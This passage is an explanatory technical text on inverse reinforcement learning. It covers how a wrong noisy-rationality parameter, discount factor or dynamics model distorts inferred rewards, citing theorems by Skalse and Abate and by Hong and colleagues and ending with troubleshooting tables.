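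A low estimate of β can have several causes. The agent may be clumsy, the list of candidate preferences may omit the right one, or the agent may make mistakes that the noisy-rationality rule doesn't describe. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish the last two. Calibration on tasks with known rewards can help. If someone's β is 5 on the calibration task and 0.2 on a similar real one, they are probably pursuing something the observer left out. The pattern of mistakes can also help, since clumsiness tends to scatter them and a missing goal tends to push them in one direction.

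The alarm also fails for the daily smoker. Someone who is trying to quit but gives in to cravings on 80% of evenings looks just like a contented smoker with β = 1.39, so an observer who started at β = 1 would raise their estimate of β.

### What theorems say about wrong models

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) study an observer who assumes one rule for how rewards lead to behaviour while the agent follows another. The observer knows the agent's whole policy and chooses a reward function that reproduces it under the assumed rule. Skalse and Abate ask whether the inferred reward function has the same best policies as the true one or, more strictly, ranks all policies in the same order.

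| Assumed rule | Errors it tolerates if only the best policies matter | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even if the agent is optimal |
| Noisy rationality | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β only |

An observer who assumes optimality treats every action the agent takes as one of the best, so a habitual slip changes the inferred preferences. Under noisy rationality, only the most frequent actions count as best. That assumption gives the right answer for an agent who follows the probit rule, for example, but the wrong one for someone trying to quit smoking who still smokes on 80% of evenings, because their worse action is the more frequent one.

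Neither rule tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of where actions lead. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), Skalse and Abate proved that nearly correct values do not always give nearly correct rewards, as they had presumed in 2023 that they would. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the functions rank all policies alike, 0.5 that their rankings are roughly unrelated, and 1 that their rankings are opposite. Three kinds of small error can lead to large distances.

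A small error in the observed policy can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. At β = 1, an agent that values apples 0.001 more than pears picks apples 50.025% of the time, and an agent with the opposite preference picks them 49.975% of the time. The distance between their rewards is 1, although they behave almost identically. Requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't help, because adding the same large amount to every outcome's reward makes the rewards bigger without affecting the choices.

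A slightly wrong discount factor can mislead the observer just as much. For the smoker who gains 2 tonight and loses 3 tomorrow, a cigarette is worth −0.7 at a discount factor of 0.9. Adding 900 to tonight's reward and subtracting 1,000 from tomorrow's leaves this value unchanged, so the observer can't tell the two versions apart. But if the true discount factor is 0.89, a cigarette is worth −0.67 with the original rewards and +9.33 with the altered ones.

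Errors about where actions lead work similarly. Suppose that on a slippery floor, an agent trying to step right is equally likely to move straight right or along either diagonal. The average reward is 1 if all three moves give 1, and also if the straight move gives −1 and each diagonal gives 2. On a dry floor, where the agent always moves straight, stepping right gives 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second.

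These results are all worst cases. They rule out a general guarantee, since a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to break it, but they don't show that large errors are common. The smoker example needs enormous rewards that almost cancel, and most sensible priors would make those very improbable. In the fruit example, the agent hardly cares which fruit it gets. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the problems, provided the restricted set still includes the true rewards.

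Hong and colleagues prove one result of each kind. On the negative side, when actions are continuous, an agent's policy can be as close as we like to the observer's model and still lead to a very wrong inference. To construct such an agent, they change its behaviour only at the exact actions in the observer's data, which no natural bias would do. On the positive side, they prove that under certain conditions

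expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and assumed policies

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The constant c measures how sharply the log probability of an action curves as the reward parameters change. Halving the error in the model of the agent halves the bound.

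One condition is that the true reward function is the only best fit under the correct model. Another is that c is above zero for both policies, which roughly means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition. Even where the conditions hold, the bound can be weak, especially for very erratic or very reliable agents, whose strength of preference is also hard to estimate. For a choice between two options whose rewards differ by at most 1, 2/c is about 800 at β = 0.1, 10 at β = 1 and 440 at β = 10.

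Skalse and Abate object that several reward functions usually fit equally well, and that Hong and colleagues mostly don't examine the curvature condition. They also note that a small squared error can hide a reversed preference, as with the values of 0.001 for the two fruits. Still, the two sets of theorems are compatible. Hong and colleagues cap the size of the rewards, which lets them show that a small error in the discount factor has a limited effect on behaviour. They also assume a single best fit, which excludes altered rewards like the smoker's.

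### Why a wrong β can still do harm

Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong β is harmless, while fitting β greatly improved the inferences in simulations by Ghosal and colleagues. These results are compatible because they concern observers who have seen different amounts of behaviour. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), a summary of their first paper, they explain that they studied the limit of infinite data and left finite data for later work. If an observer knows the whole policy, a wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards, which doesn't change the ranking of policies.

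With only a few choices, a wrong β also changes how much each choice counts. Suppose an agent with β = 1 prefers apples, and the observer starts at even odds. The table shows the chance that the observer becomes more than 99% sure of the opposite:

| Choices | Observer assumes β = 1 | Observer assumes β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 27% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 12% |
| 25 | 0.05% | 0.7% |
| 101 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

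The false confidence disappears as the choices accumulate, as the theorem implies, but the error in scale remains. With unlimited data, the observer who assumes β = 5 concludes that apples are worth only 0.2 more than pears, when the true difference is 1. The observer still offers the right fruit, but would wrongly offer pears if apples cost the agent an extra 0.5.

More data also don't correct for the wrong kind of error model. In experiments by Chan and colleagues, treating biased agents as noisily rational harmed inference far more than the biases did when the observer modelled them correctly. This agrees with the theorems, because a myopic agent that regularly takes the worse action falls outside the class of agents that noisy rationality can accommodate.

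The table below matches common symptoms to their likely causes.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The posterior is about as wide as the prior | Few choices, low β or nearly equal options | Collect more choices, or more varied ones |
| The conclusion changes with β | The data fix only β times the rewards | Calibrate β, or add a cost of known size |
| Near-certainty after a few choices | β set too high, or related choices treated as independent | Average over β, or model what the choices have in common |
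| The inference fails on simulated agents | A programming error, a poor sampler or too little data | Fix this before using real choices |
| The estimate of β falls | A clumsy agent, a missing preference or the wrong error model | Calibrate on known rewards and look for a pattern in the mistakes |
| Predictions fail when circumstances change | Equivalent rewards, or a systematic error read as a preference | Fit choices from both settings and add models of bias |
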